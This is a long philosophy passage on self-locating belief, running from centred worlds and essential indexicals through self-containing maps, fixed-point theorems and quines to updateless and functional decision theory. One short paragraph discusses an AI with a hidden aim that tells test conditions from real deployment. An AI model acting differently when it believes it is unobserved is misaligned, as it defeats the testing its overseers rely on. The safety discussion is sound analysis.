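What each god knows leaves two possibilities, ⟨W, M⟩ and ⟨W, T⟩, where W is the gods' world, M is the god who throws manna and T is the god who throws thunderbolts. Learning a proposition could only rule out W, which would remove both pairs. To find out that he lives on the tallest mountain, M has to rule out ⟨W, T⟩ and keep ⟨W, M⟩. If we add a second world with two inhabitants of its own, there are four propositions, because there are four ways to choose a set of worlds. But there are also four centred worlds, which give sixteen properties. Each of the twelve properties that correspond to no proposition applies to one inhabitant of at least one world and not to the other.

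The same method covers time. Lewis describes an insomniac who knows that he lies awake through the whole night of 13–14 February 1978, wondering what time it is. He knows which world is his and which person he is, but at 3:49 a.m. he doesn't know that it is 3:49. Lewis takes the believer to be a brief stage of the man's life, which doesn't ascribe to itself the property of being at 3:49.

Lewis and Perry differ most clearly over Heimson, a madman who thinks he is David Hume and says to himself, "I wrote the *Treatise*." Hume once said the same to himself, and he was right. Perry holds that the two men are in the same belief state but believe different things, one about Heimson and the other about Hume. Lewis holds that they believe the same thing, because both ascribe to themselves the property of having written the *Treatise*, which only Hume has. Lewis wanted to use what people believe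 to identify states of the head by their causes and effects, and Heimson's head might match Hume's in every way that matters. Perry uses belief states for this instead, so the two accounts can explain the same behaviour.

Before Lewis's paper, Perry had found that sentences that are true for some people and not for others didn't solve the problem by themselves. He imagines a professor who writes "My meeting starts now" on the board and believes all morning that this is true for him at noon, yet stays in his chair when noon comes. The shopper likewise may believe that "I am making a mess" is true for the man in the mirror without realising that he is that man. Lewis avoids this objection only if ascribing a property to oneself differs from ascribing it to someone who happens to be oneself. In *Primitive Self-Ascription* (2015), Richard Holton stresses that Lewis treats self-ascription as basic,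 with no analysis. So a robot's designer could use centred worlds to state exactly what the robot has to find out, but would still have to build something that counts as self-ascription.

### Stalnaker's alternative

The American philosopher Robert Stalnaker argued that ordinary propositions are enough. On his view, a god who doesn't know which god he is also doesn't know which world he lives in. He could be in W or in another world, V, which has all the same qualities but in which the two gods have traded places. W and V differ only in haecceities, the properties of being one particular individual, so no description separates them.

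Lewis had already considered an analysis of this kind. Suppose the god on the tallest mountain knows that he lives in W and not in V. For all he knows, he might still be living on either of two mountains in W. He knows the proposition that he would express by saying "I am on the tallest mountain", but he doesn't know that his sentence expresses it. A defender of Stalnaker has to deny that the god could know his world is W without knowing which god he is. That is defensible, since telling W from V means knowing which individual is where, but it makes knowing which world one lives in depend on more than anyone could write in an encyclopedia.

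Wolfgang Schwarz compares Lewis's and Stalnaker's systems in *Stalnaker on self-location*. Lewis's believer rules out centred worlds whose centre has some property, while Stalnaker's rules out ordinary worlds in which the individual with a certain haecceity has that property at a certain time. Each of Lewis's centred worlds corresponds to infinitely many of Stalnaker's worlds, which differ in how the other haecceities are distributed. In *Stalnaker on self-location II*, Schwarz considers what Lingens believes when he says "I am sad". Stalnaker's answer is that the person producing that particular utterance is sad. This involves an actual utterance, whereas Lewis describes beliefs entirely in terms of qualities. A robot built on Stalnaker's plan would need a term in its world model that stood for one individual without describing it, and its program would have to use that term for the robot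 itself.

Caie and Ninan (2025), in *First-Person Propositions*, defend the view that beliefs are about propositions by asking what it takes for two people to agree. On that view, two people agree when they believe the same proposition. The same rule fails if, as Lewis held, people believe properties by ascribing them to themselves. Hume and Heimson both ascribe to themselves the property of being Hume, but they don't agree, since Hume is right and Heimson is wrong. Caie and Ninan also argue that, on Lewis's view, in many cases one person could not know of any content that believing it would mean agreeing with someone else. Some beliefs that people easily share would then be incommunicable in principle.

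They still think self-ascription is psychologically important, and they offer two ways to explain it through propositions. A person x ascribes a property to himself either by believing, of x, that x has it, or by believing a particular, more descriptive proposition. They prefer the second explanation. The first has to account for the mirror case, in which the shopper seems to believe of himself that he is making a mess without ascribing that property to himself.

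### The sceptics, and the replies about action

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013) that there is nothing special to explain, and Ofra Magidor reaches a similar conclusion in "The Myth of the De Se" (2015). They point out that reports of belief are generally opaque: swapping two names for the same thing can turn a true report into a false one, as in Russell's puzzle about George IV. Explanations of action are opaque too. If Lois Lane wants Superman's help and sees Clark Kent, she may walk past him, although he is Superman. "She saw Superman" doesn't explain why she walked past, but nobody concludes that "Superman" is an essential name that calls for a new theory of belief.

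Defenders of the essential indexical reply that we can complete the explanation in Lois's case by adding that she didn't know Clark Kent was Superman. In the shopper's case, adding another name or description leaves open whether he believes he is the person it refers to. This contrast is less clear than it looks, because Lois also has to believe that Clark Kent is near *her*. The sceptics can accept this and ask why any explanation of action needs an "I".

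Cappelen and Dever offer explanations of action that don't require a first-person belief. François believes that François is about to be shot, wants François not to be shot, believes that François will be safe if he ducks under the table, and ducks. They don't think he also needs to believe that he is François, because an agent can perform only some actions, and his beliefs and desires determine which of those he performs. François can duck but can't make anyone else duck.

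In ordinary cases of opacity, we explain why people behave differently by finding a difference in how they think of something. But two agents could have exactly the same beliefs and desires, including the same names and descriptions for everyone involved, and it may still be rational for one to duck and the other to call for help. For example, the three storeroom robots could share a complete file and the goal that the robot with the red lamp should charge its battery, yet only that robot ought to drive to the charger.

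A sceptic can answer that the robots differ in their wiring. A programmer could connect A's motors to the rule "when the robot with the red lamp has a flat battery, drive to the charger" and give B and C different rules. A would then act correctly without a belief about which robot it is. But if somebody moves the lamp from A to B, A's rule sends A to the charger when B's battery is flat. To correct the mistake, A needs a state outside the shared file that links its motors to one entry in the file and that it can change in response to evidence. Those who believe in essential indexicals will call this state a *de se* belief, while a sceptic can call it part of the machinery that turns beliefs into movement.

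Ruth Millikan had separated the need for such a state from the need for an indexical in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990). She argues that an agent generally has to take account of its relations to things around it in order to act, and that these are not generally the relations that give an indexical its referent. Someone reaching for a cup has to allow for its distance and direction, but doesn't have to consider who is thinking the word "I". She thinks an agent needs a mental name for itself that has a special connection to its abilities. This name needn't be indexical, because it always stands for the same agent. Her account works well for a single person, but in robots that share a program such a name would behave just as "I" does.

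Perry (2022) maintains in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* that essential indexicals exist, at least in the sense he had in mind in the 1970s. The sceptics have a good case that the failure of substitution doesn't by itself prove this, since substitution also fails with ordinary names. The argument from agents with the same beliefs is harder for them to answer, because they have to explain the difference between the agents by something other than what the agents believe.

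### Self-location in AI systems

Writers on AI safety have applied the distinction between knowledge of the world and indexical information to "situational awareness", an AI system's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in. Suppose a system has a hidden aim that its developers would not accept. To pursue that aim competently, the system needs to know how its actions will affect the world, and also whether it is running in a test or somewhere its actions have real effects. Developers are unlikely to give up the first kind of knowledge, because it makes the system useful, but they might try to keep the system uncertain about where and when it is running. Critics answer that rough clues may be enough. A system asked to plan a publicity campaign for a named product can infer a good deal about where somebody will use the answer, even if it learns little about the computer it is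 running on. The uncertainty also wouldn't help much against a person who wanted to misuse the system, because that person could supply both the harmful goal and the missing information.

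## A map that lies inside the area it shows

Lingens read a detailed account of the library but couldn't tell from it where in the library he was. But the account was also in the library, and a description might help its reader more if it lies inside the place it describes. The American philosopher Josiah Royce examined an extreme case of such a description in *The One, the Many, and the Infinite* (1899), an essay attached to his book *The World and the Individual*.

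Royce imagines an exact map of England drawn on a levelled patch of English ground, showing every natural or artificial marking on the country's surface. The map is itself one of those markings, so it has to include a smaller picture of itself, which has to include a still smaller one, and so on "without limit". If an observer with perfect eyesight found a last map, with no smaller map inside it, he would know that the mapmaker had not carried out the plan.

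Royce admits that nobody could draw such a map, but he argues that the endless series follows from the map's existence. If we learned that a perfect map of England existed on English soil, we would have to accept that infinitely many maps were there already. Royce connects this with the German mathematician Richard Dedekind's definition of an infinite collection, which is one whose members can all be paired, one to one, with the members of only a part of it. The whole numbers are infinite by this definition, because we can pair each number with its double. No finite collection can be paired with a part of itself in this way, so a map made of finitely many specks can't have a separate speck for every speck in England, including the map's own. Whether an agent can fit a full model of itself inside itself in some other way, such as by compressing it, is a separate question.

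### Why the maps close in on a single point

Royce remarks that the maps within maps would cluster around "a limiting point". Suppose the scale is 1:100,000. England is roughly 600 km long, so the map is about 6 m long, the picture of the map on it is about 0.06 mm long, and each later picture is 100,000 times shorter than the one before. The maps eventually become shorter than the distance between any two given points, so no two points can both lie inside every map. If space has no gaps, exactly one point lies inside every map. That point's image on the map also lies inside every map, so the image must be the point itself.

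This is an instance of the contraction mapping theorem, which the Polish mathematician Stefan Banach published in 1922. Suppose a rule sends every point of a space to a point of the same space, and always shrinks the distance between two points by at least some fixed proportion. Then exactly one point stays where it is, and anyone who applies the rule over and over, from any starting point, gets closer and closer to it. In symbols, let X be a non-empty complete metric space with distance d, let f send X into X, and let c be a number with 0 ≤ c < 1 such that

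d( f(x), f(y) ) ≤ c · d(x, y) for all x and y in X

Then exactly one x* in X satisfies f(x*) = x*, and the sequence x₀, f(x₀), f(f(x₀)), … converges to x* for any starting point x₀ in X. "Complete" means that every sequence whose terms eventually all get arbitrarily close to one another converges to a point in the space.

There can't be two fixed points. If f leaves both x and y in place, the distance between them is also the distance between their images, which is at most c times as large. Since c is less than 1, that distance must be zero, so x and y are the same point. A fixed point exists because each step of the sequence is at most c times as long as the one before. The steps therefore shrink fast enough for the sequence to converge, and f leaves the limit in place. The rule for the half-sum phrase is a contraction with c = 1/2, but the rules for SELF and the plus-one phrase don't shrink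 distances.

### A metre of paper on a hundred kilometres of road

A 1:100,000 map of a straight road 100 km long is 1 m long and gives each kilometre one centimetre. Suppose someone lays it along the road with its left end at kilometre 40, so that the printed distances increase in the same direction as the real ones. The map then shows the point at x km at

f(x) = 40 + x/100,000

The start of the road appears at kilometre 40 and the end at kilometre 40.001. A point that lies on its own image satisfies x = 40 + x/100,000, so 0.99999x = 40 and x is about 40.0004. That is 40 cm from the map's left end, which is where the map shows kilometre 40, its own location.

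Applying f repeatedly from kilometre 0 gives 40, then 40.0004, then 40.000400004. Starting from kilometre 100 gives 40.001, then 40.00040001. If the printer tried to follow Royce's plan, the picture of the map on the map would be a hundredth of a millimetre long, and the next picture about as wide as an atom. But the fixed point doesn't depend on these pictures. The map shows every point of the road, including those under the paper, even if the printer leaves out the picture of the map.

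If someone moves the sheet so that its left end is at kilometre 70, the equation becomes x = 70 + x/100,000. The solution is about 70.0007, so the fixed point is now 70 cm from the sheet's left end, though nothing printed has changed. Its position depends on where the map lies as well as on what the map shows. If the sheet lies beyond the end of the road, f no longer sends the road into itself, and no point of the road lies on its own image.

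The printer might try to record the map's position by drawing a small sheet at the 40 cm mark and labelling it "this map". The label is true on a copy at kilometre 40 but false on one at kilometre 70. The printer could change it to "a copy of this map lies at kilometre 40", which is true on both copies, but a reader at kilometre 70 can't learn from it where he is. If the printer draws both copies, each reader finds two pictures of a sheet and has to work out which one shows the sheet in front of him. The robots with the shared file had the same problem.

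### "You are here"

Maps in shopping malls deal with this with a red dot and the words "you are here". Rupert (2007), reviewing Jenann Ismael's book *The Situated Self*, explains that the dot refers to a location partly by being there. The right place for the dot on the map depends on where the board hangs, so whoever hangs the board has to add it, and a printer can't add it to every copy in advance.

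Readers can still misunderstand the dot. Price (2012), in *Abusing One's Position*, recalls a couple at a large American airport trying to find themselves on a map. The man pointed to the red dot in the key beside the map and said they were "right off the map". Both dots were tokens of the same symbol, but the one in the key was there to explain what the type means, and only the one on the map marked a place in the airport.

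In *From Vicious Circle to Infinite Regress and Back Again*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen imagines finding a map in the gutter with such an arrow on it. Even a reader who understands the arrow can use it only if he can add "I am in front of this map", in the conditions for which the mapmaker intended the arrow. Van Fraassen argues that the map can't contain this information. A bigger map could show that he is reading the first one at a certain spot, but a reader of the bigger map would still need to know "I am that man".

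Some agents don't need a map with their own position marked on it. Price retells Perry's example of the Z-landers, who discuss the local weather without a word for the place where they live. They need a neutral map, and a way of marking their own position on it, only when they travel or talk to people elsewhere. Ismael (2011), in *Responses to Symposiasts*, accepts that an agent can act without a first-person symbol if its representations are already tied to its own situation. A robot can stop when its front camera registers an obstacle two metres ahead, but it has to mark its own position if it relies on the shared ceiling picture.

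### Ismael's account of fixed points

*Précis of The Situated Self* (Ismael 2011) treats representation as a relation R between the elements of a medium, such as marks on paper, and the elements of a domain, such as places. An element of the medium is usually different from what it represents, as a portrait is different from its sitter. R(x, y) is a fixed point if x = y. The spot 40 cm along the road map is a fixed point because it is both the map's symbol for a place and the place itself.

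Ismael thinks that such points let a map's user move between the map and the world. For example, −40 degrees Celsius is the same temperature as −40 degrees Fahrenheit, and someone who also knows the size of a degree on each scale can use this temperature to convert all the others. Similarly, an inscription that correctly states its own latitude and longitude helps connect the Eiffel Tower's coordinates with the tower itself.

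In an earlier example in *Science and the Phenomenal*, Ismael (1999) sits at a corner table in a café and identifies being "here" with being at the coordinates her map gives the table. The paper says such identifications are stipulations that interpret the map, or follow from such stipulations. That is plausible for a bare grid of coordinates that nobody has connected with a territory. But the road map already has a scale and a starting point, so anyone who sticks a "you are here" label at the 55 cm mark when the sheet lies at kilometre 40 has made a mistake.

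Rupert objects that a single fixed point doesn't help a traveller much. If the reader of the road map knows he is at the 40 cm mark but doesn't know the scale, he can't tell how far away the town at 60 cm is. If he knows the scale but not which way the map faces, the town could be 20 km away in either direction. If someone turns the sheet end for end, it still has exactly one fixed point, but a reader who follows it towards kilometre 60 will arrive at kilometre 20.

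Ismael states in her book that one point calibrates the whole map only if each element of the map has a different relation to that point. Rupert thinks she underestimates how hard this condition is to meet. In the précis, Ismael adds that n reference points are enough in n dimensions if no symmetry remains. On the road, one point is enough once the reader knows the direction. On a flat map of known scale, fixing one point still lets the map turn around that point. A second point fixes the map's direction, provided the map isn't a mirror image.

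Ismael claims that self-location in a mind is likewise a "reflexive mapping" between a model and the place the model occupies. On her view, the "self" in "self-representation" works like the "self" in "self-supporting". It means only that a thing bears the relation to itself, and it doesn't name an object. She also treats the agent as the physical thing that embodies the model, so the model has no separate reader who, like van Fraassen's lost man, must know that he is in front of the map.

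*Saving the Baby* (Ismael 2006) illustrates this with a ship that steers by a map. The crew take readings, and the ship's systems use them to work out its coordinates and place a model ship on the map. A computer compares that position with the destination and chooses a course, the crew carry it out, and the cycle repeats. The crew could be automatons with no idea where the ship is, because the map holds that information. The model ship moves when the ship does, unlike the printed picture of the sheet at kilometre 40.

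### Where the mark and the fixed point come apart

An inaccurate map can still have exactly one fixed point. Suppose the printer gives the first 50 km of the road 60 cm of paper and the last 50 km only 40 cm. The map still shrinks every distance, and if its left end lies at kilometre 40, the fixed point is 48 cm along. The map shows a town at kilometre 50 at the 60 cm mark, so a reader who has correctly found his own location on the map but trusts the stated scale expects to travel 12 km to the town, although it is 10 km away. Printing a bridge that doesn't exist wouldn't move the fixed point, though it would make "the map beside the bridge" a useless description. But if the printer leaves out the road between kilometres 35 and 45, the place where the map lies isn't shown, so there is nowhere correct to mark it.

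Two copies of the map in different places each have their own fixed point, a point that lies on its own image. The description "the point that lies on its own image" therefore picks out one point only if we say which copy we mean. A rule for placing a mark works better when a map is copied. If two ships in different places carry identical maps and each follows the rule "put the mark at the position your instruments show", each ship's map gets a different mark.

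The mark can also be away from the fixed point. Suppose the owners keep the map in a harbour office, inside the area it shows, and steer the ship by radio. The map's fixed point is then in the office, but the mark that should guide the ship shows a position at sea. That mark belongs to the ship because the ship's instruments determine where the mark goes and the ship's rudder responds to it. So self-location has to connect the representation with the place from which the agent senses and acts, not just with the place the representation occupies. The two places coincide only if the agent carries its map around. Ismael's book allows for this, since by Rupert's account it explains a red dot on an internal map largely by the dot's role in determining the agent's movements.

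We recognise a certain state as the agent's mark because, when the agent wants to leave the room, its body moves from the marked position towards the door. Rupert also objects that this assumes the agent's desire is already about leaving the room. Ismael can't take the content of desires for granted, because she also uses fixed points to answer Putnam's question of how a mind's terms get their referents. Rupert would have causal connections determine both what the desire is about and what the mark stands for. His objection is more serious for Ismael's answer to Putnam than for the ship, whose designers can decide what counts as its destination before it sails.

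The theorem doesn't need a spatial map, but the representation must be spread out in the same dimension as the things it represents. For example, a one-hour talk could cover all 8,760 hours of a year at an even pace, with forecasts for the part still to come. If the talk begins 5,000 hours into that year, then at exactly one moment, about 34 minutes in, the speaker describes that same moment. A wall calendar has no such point because it represents days as squares laid out in space, so someone has to move a marker every morning to show the current day.

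Ismael extends her account to experience using the example of a room with one mirrored wall. Each point on the mirror's surface belongs to both the room and the image, so every point on that surface is a fixed point. A reflection preserves distances, so the theorem doesn't limit it to one fixed point. She thinks a person's present experience is a surface of this kind, because it represents the world and is also part of it. Rupert illustrates the idea with the sentence "His hair was as black as the ink in which these words are written", which represents a colour by having that colour. This can connect a word with a colour, but every copy of the sentence in the same ink has the same colour, so the colour doesn't distinguish one copy from another.

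Price describes a model that needs a mark but has no fixed point. The model lists possible bodies of evidence and the probability of some event given each one. To use it, a person has to find the evidence he actually has in the list, which Price compares to placing a red dot. The storeroom robots' file also has no fixed point, because its entries are numbers in a computer's memory and none of them is a robot. A robot therefore can't find itself by looking for an entry that coincides with what it represents. It needs a pointer to one entry, and that pointer must be connected to the robot's own sensors and motors.

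## A program that contains its own source code

A complete map that lies inside the area it shows has to contain endlessly many smaller maps. A computer program can produce a complete copy of its own text without this regress, because it can store part of the text and build the rest from that part. The code to do this can be as short as a few dozen characters.

Suppose a programmer wants the storeroom robot's program to contain its own source code, the text that the programmer wrote. Pasting the code into the program as a quotation fails, because the program is then longer than the quotation. The trick is to store a template with a gap in it and fill the gap with the template itself. Programmers call a program that prints its own text, without reading it from a file, a quine, after the American philosopher W. V. Quine. This one is in the language Python:

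```
s = 's = {!r}; print(s.format(s))'; print(s.format(s))
```

The first of the line's two instructions gives the name s to the template, which is the text between the outer quotation marks. In the template, {!r} marks a gap for a text together with its quotation marks. The second instruction puts the template into its own gap and prints the result. The output begins with "s = ", continues with the template in quotation marks, and ends with "; print(s.format(s))", so it matches the program character for character.

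No expression in this program means "this program". The name s stands only for the template, which is about half of the text. With a small change, the program can keep its text and use it:

```
s = 's = {!r}; me = s.format(s); print(len(me))'; me = s.format(s); print(len(me))
```

Now "me" stands for the whole text, and the program prints its length, 82 characters. The programmer could have written "spam" instead of "me" throughout. The last instruction could do something else with the text, such as check it for errors, as long as the programmer makes the same change inside the template. The half-sum phrase could get a referent only if it already had one. This self-description is grounded, by a test like Kripke's, because "me" gets its value from s, which already has a value.

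The American logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that programs can obtain their own text for any computable task. Let Q be a computable procedure that takes a program text x and some further data y. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that there is a program p such that, for every y,

p(y) = Q(p, y)

So running p on y gives the same result as running Q on p's own text and y. To construct p, let fill(x, z) be the text of a program that runs x with its first input fixed as z. Let r be a program that takes x and y and computes Q(fill(x, x), y), and let p be fill(r, r). Running p on y then means running r on r and y, which computes Q(fill(r, r), y). Since p is fill(r, r), this is Q(p, y). Here r serves as the template, and fill(r, r) fills the template's gap with the template's own text.

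Logicians often state the theorem as a result about fixed points. For every computable rule f that turns program texts into program texts, some program e behaves exactly as f(e) does. The texts of e and f(e) can differ, because many different texts can produce the same behaviour. For example, if f adds a blank line to the end of a program, it changes every text, so no text is a fixed point of f, but many programs behave the same with the extra line.

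A program can contain its own text and still be unable to work out its own output. Let Q run the program x and add one to the result. The theorem supplies a program p that runs itself and adds one to the result. The text of p is definite, but if p returned a number, that number would be one more than itself, so p runs for ever. The phrase "one more than the number this phrase denotes" failed to denote a number for the same reason.

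### Whether an agent fits inside its own head

Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent can't model its environment in every detail, because it would have to model itself in every detail too, and that self-model would be as big as the whole agent.

Critics offer quines as a counterexample. The second program above stores a template of 42 characters and uses it to compute all 82 characters of its own text. A description can be shorter than the thing it describes if the thing has a pattern. A quine has one, because most of the text after the template repeats the template.

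It is also unclear what "smaller" means for programs. Suppose A and A′ have different texts but always behave alike, and the world's program contains the text of A′ and something more. A′ can't contain the full text of the world's program, because A′ would then be longer than itself. But A can contain all of it, including the text of A′, which makes the agent's text longer than the text of the world it acts in. A then has an exact model of that world, although it may still have to discover that A′ behaves the same way A does.

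Another reply is that an agent doesn't have to write its model out in full. The model can include a rule for producing a copy of itself, and the agent can apply the rule only as far as a question requires. Royce's endless series of maps also follows from a single rule, whether or not anyone draws the maps. The difficulty is which questions the agent can answer this way, and how quickly. If it tries to predict its next move by running a complete copy of itself, the copy first runs another copy, and so on, so none of them ever reaches a prediction.

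A quine leaves out its interpreter, the program that carries out instructions such as "print", so some people doubt that it is a complete self-description. A programmer could add the source code of the interpreter, and even of a whole operating system, to the template. Some hardware would still have to run the program, but the template could include the processor's circuit diagram as well, because a description of a processor doesn't have to do the processor's work.

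An agent's self-model couldn't include a complete record of the machine's state at each moment. Suppose a robot's memory has n bits and the robot reserves k of them, fewer than n, for a model of that memory. The memory has 2ⁿ possible states, but the model has only 2ᵏ, so some states must share a model. Compression can shorten the record of a state that has a pattern, but no method can shorten every record. Demski and Garrabrant are therefore right if "in every detail" includes the momentary state of every part, but wrong if the self-model needs to contain only the agent's program. An agent could also model only its inputs and outputs, but then it couldn't learn anything from a technician's scan of its circuits.

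Demski and Garrabrant describe a further obstacle, unrelated to size. If an agent predicts its own action and then reacts to the prediction, any prediction it makes may turn out wrong. Its position would be like that of someone mapping the final route of an unfinished road when the construction crew will read the map and build the road somewhere else. Every map will be wrong, however much paper the mapmaker has.

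### An agent that proves things about itself

*What a reduction of “could” could look like* (Slepnev, 2010) describes an agent that makes decisions by reasoning about its own source code. The post appeared on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. It builds on updateless decision theory, Wei Dai's proposal that an agent should do whatever its earlier self would have committed to do.

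The agent is a program A that takes no input and returns a number standing for an action. The world is a program U that also takes no input. U calls A and returns a payoff. The agent has the text of both programs, and it searches for formal proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form

if A() = a, then U() = u

It then returns the action a that goes with the highest u it has found.

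Slepnev's example is Newcomb's problem. A person may take a closed box, or may take both the closed box and a clear one that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that the person would leave the clear one, and nothing otherwise. Let action 1 be taking only the closed box and action 2 be taking both. If the predictor makes her prediction by running the agent's program, the world is

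```
U():
    closed = 0 if A() = 2, otherwise 1,000,000
    clear  = 1,000 if A() = 2, otherwise 0
    return closed + clear
```

If A() = 1, the first line gives 1,000,000 and the second gives 0, so U() = 1,000,000. If A() = 2, the first line gives 0 and the second gives 1,000, so U() = 1,000. Both proofs are short, and neither depends on how A works. The agent finds them and returns 1.

The agent is deterministic and doesn't return 2, so the statement about action 2 is true only because its condition, A() = 2, is false. But the agent can't prove that A() = 2 is false while it is deciding. If it could, it could also prove that A() = 2 leads to a payoff of two million, since anything follows from a contradiction. Provided this longer proof was still within its limit, the agent would then return 2, contradicting what it had proved. So if its proof system is consistent, it won't find a proof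 that A() = 2 is false in time. We can use this argument from outside to work out that the agent returns 1, but the agent can't use it, because it would first have to prove that its own proof system is consistent. By a theorem of Kurt Gödel, no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.

Slepnev's argument guarantees that what the agent proves about the action it takes is true, but not that its other conclusions are sensible. Demski and Garrabrant show how serious this limitation can be with the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and the world returns the amount it takes. Their agent looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

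Let P be the statement "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". Suppose P has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5. The first half of P is then true, and so is the second half, because the agent doesn't take the $10. So if P has a proof, P is true, and the agent's proof system can establish this from the two texts. But by a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system that proves "if P has a proof, then P is true" also proves P. In symbols, with □ for "has a proof",

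□(□P → P) → □P

So P has a proof, and an agent that searches long enough finds it and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof.

An agent that checks the shortest proofs first takes the $10 in this world, but if the world's program is harder to predict, the spurious proof may be shorter. Uncertainty about the hardware doesn't reliably help either, because an agent may believe that it would take an unusual path only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and so expect every unusual path to end badly.

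One remedy is a rule that *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) calls playing chicken with the universe. If the agent's proof system proves that the agent won't take some action, the agent takes that action at once. Suppose the system proved that action 1 in Newcomb's problem yields $42. It also proves that action 1 yields $1,000,000, and the action can't yield both amounts, so the system would prove that the agent doesn't take action 1. The agent would then take it, making that conclusion false. A system that proves only truths therefore can't prove the $42 claim. But to follow the rule fully, the agent has to know whether any such proof exists, however long. That requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program ever stops.

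### What the text fits

The text that a quine supplies fits exactly one program, so it meets Russell's conditions as a description of a type. But any number of tokens of that program may fit it. In Newcomb's problem, U calls A twice, once for the prediction and once for the actual choice. Both calls run the same text, and A does not determine which call it is. Its reasoning requires only that both calls return the same number.

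The robots in the storeroom do need to distinguish themselves from one another. If all three run the same program, "the robot that runs this text" describes all of them and doesn't help the one with the flat battery find its entry in the camera's file.

The copies sometimes do not need to identify their own entries, because they can choose a rule instead of an action. For example, if they all choose the rule "if the battery sensor reads low, drive to the charger", only the robot with a low reading drives off.

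Goals can also depend on which copy is which. If two robots run the same program, and its goal is that "this robot" gets the charger, they will compete for it even though their code is identical. If the goal is instead that some robot running this program gets the charger, their goals are the same. *Notes on "Can you control the past?"* claims that if your algorithm runs in many places, there is no additional fact about which of them is really you. That is reasonable when every run makes the same decision. But there is a fact about which motors a given run controls, and a robot that needs charging has to use that fact to reach the charger.

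An agent that looks for its own source code in the world can also miss a program whose answer depends on the same decision. *Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov, 2010) replaces the predictor's copy of A with a program A2 that gives the same answer as A but may otherwise be nothing like it. Suppose the agent overlooks this connection and treats A2's answer as fixed. If A2 returns 1, taking only the closed box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,001,000. If A2 returns 2, the payoffs are nothing and $1,000. Taking both boxes looks better by $1,000 either way, so the agent takes both. But A2 gives the same answer as A, so it also returns 2, and the agent gets $1,000. An agent that first proves A() = A2() can recover the original two statements, and it takes only the closed box.

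A third program could stand in for the choice itself. The world's program would then not mention A, and no part of it would fit the description "the program with this text", although two of its parts would give the agent's answer. Nesov concludes that a decision problem shouldn't specify in advance where the agent's decision enters the world. The agent should work that out from the two definitions, and until it does, it is "nowhere and everywhere". He calls this idea ambient control, because the agent controls whatever depends on facts about its decision, wherever that is.

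A description of the agent by its output alone would also fit programs that aren't the agent. If A returns 1, it has the same output as a program whose only instruction is "return 1", but nobody would call that program a copy of the agent. The agent doesn't confuse the two, because it can't prove that they agree until it knows its own answer. It can prove in advance that A2 agrees with it if, for example, A2 is a translation of A into another language by a method that never changes what a program does. In effect, the agent treats as itself any program that it can prove, before deciding, will agree with it. It may miss some cases, since no general method can tell whether two programs behave alike.

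### "This very function"

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes the agent in a way meant to cover all these cases. According to the paper, a rational agent asks, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" The function is a fixed mathematical rule that takes beliefs and goals and gives an action. Programs with different texts can compute the same function, so A and A2 no longer count as different. Levinstein and Soares later presented the theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), published in *The Journal of Philosophy*.

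Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate it with twins who reason in exactly the same way. Each twin chooses, in a separate room, whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. According to causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it causes, each twin should defect, because that earns her an extra $1,000 whatever her sister does. A functional decision theorist considers how the reasoning they share should end. It will end the same way in both rooms, so she cooperates. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that the causal theorist imagines changing a token, her own action, while the functional theorist imagines changing the type.

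Yudkowsky and Soares compare such agents to calculators. If two working calculators add 6288 and 1048, both show 7336, and someone who sees one display can infer the other. They say both displays "subjunctively depend" on the function that the calculators compute. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, there is no such dependence between their colours, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the one in Paris had been green.

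For a program that has its own text, "this very function" could be short for "the function that this text computes in this language", with the text written out in full. A person has no such text, so she can pick out the function only by attending to her current reasoning. Neither method picks out a single thing in the world, because the twins both compute the function, and so, in a sense, does a predictor with an accurate model of them.

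Under the theory, the agent must also suppose something impossible. If a function outputs "cooperate" for certain inputs, it does so necessarily, just as 6288 plus 1048 necessarily equals 7336, but she has to imagine it outputting "defect". Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that no satisfactory account of such reasoning exists and call this the theory's main drawback. Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which is an ordinary centred proposition, true of some possible agents and false of others. This would avoid the impossible supposition, but it needs the "I" that the phrase "this very function" seemed to replace. Yudkowsky and Soares reject a related idea, that the agent should imagine using a different function. To get Newcomb's problem right, she would also have to imagine that everyone who predicts her actual function predicts that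 it behaves like the other one, which brings back the impossible supposition.

### Which function a machine computes

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill argues that nothing settles which function "this very function" refers to. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that puts a minus sign in front of an answer exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. For 2 + 2, the first shows 4 and the second shows −4. If the foreign minus sign means what ours does, the second machine adds the numbers and then reverses the sign, so the two compute different functions. If people in that country write −4 for positive four, the machines compute the same function in different notation. MacAskill holds that there are only two physical processes here, and that no deeper fact makes one reading correct.

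Likewise, whether a predictor runs the agent's algorithm would then depend on how we read the predictor's symbols. The agent should take one box if it runs her algorithm and both if it runs a different one. MacAskill adds that on most accounts of physical computation, a single process can run very many algorithms at once, because we can match physical states with computational ones in many ways. If some part of the American economy happened to match the agent's function, she would have to imagine the economy changing along with her choice.

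MacAskill reassigns the meanings of a machine's outputs without changing the machine. His argument resembles Putnam's argument about reference, in which Putnam reassigned the referents of words while keeping every sentence true.

Defenders of the theory answer that the two calculators are connected on either reading. Anyone who knows what one displays can work out what the other displays, so both depend on the same sum. The agent needs to know what varies with her decision, whether or not we call the two functions the same. She can predict a twin just as well if its program writes "defect" where hers writes "cooperate", provided she knows how the outputs lead to actions. MacAskill anticipates this reply and thinks the same indeterminacy affects any account of when one process depends on the algorithm another runs.

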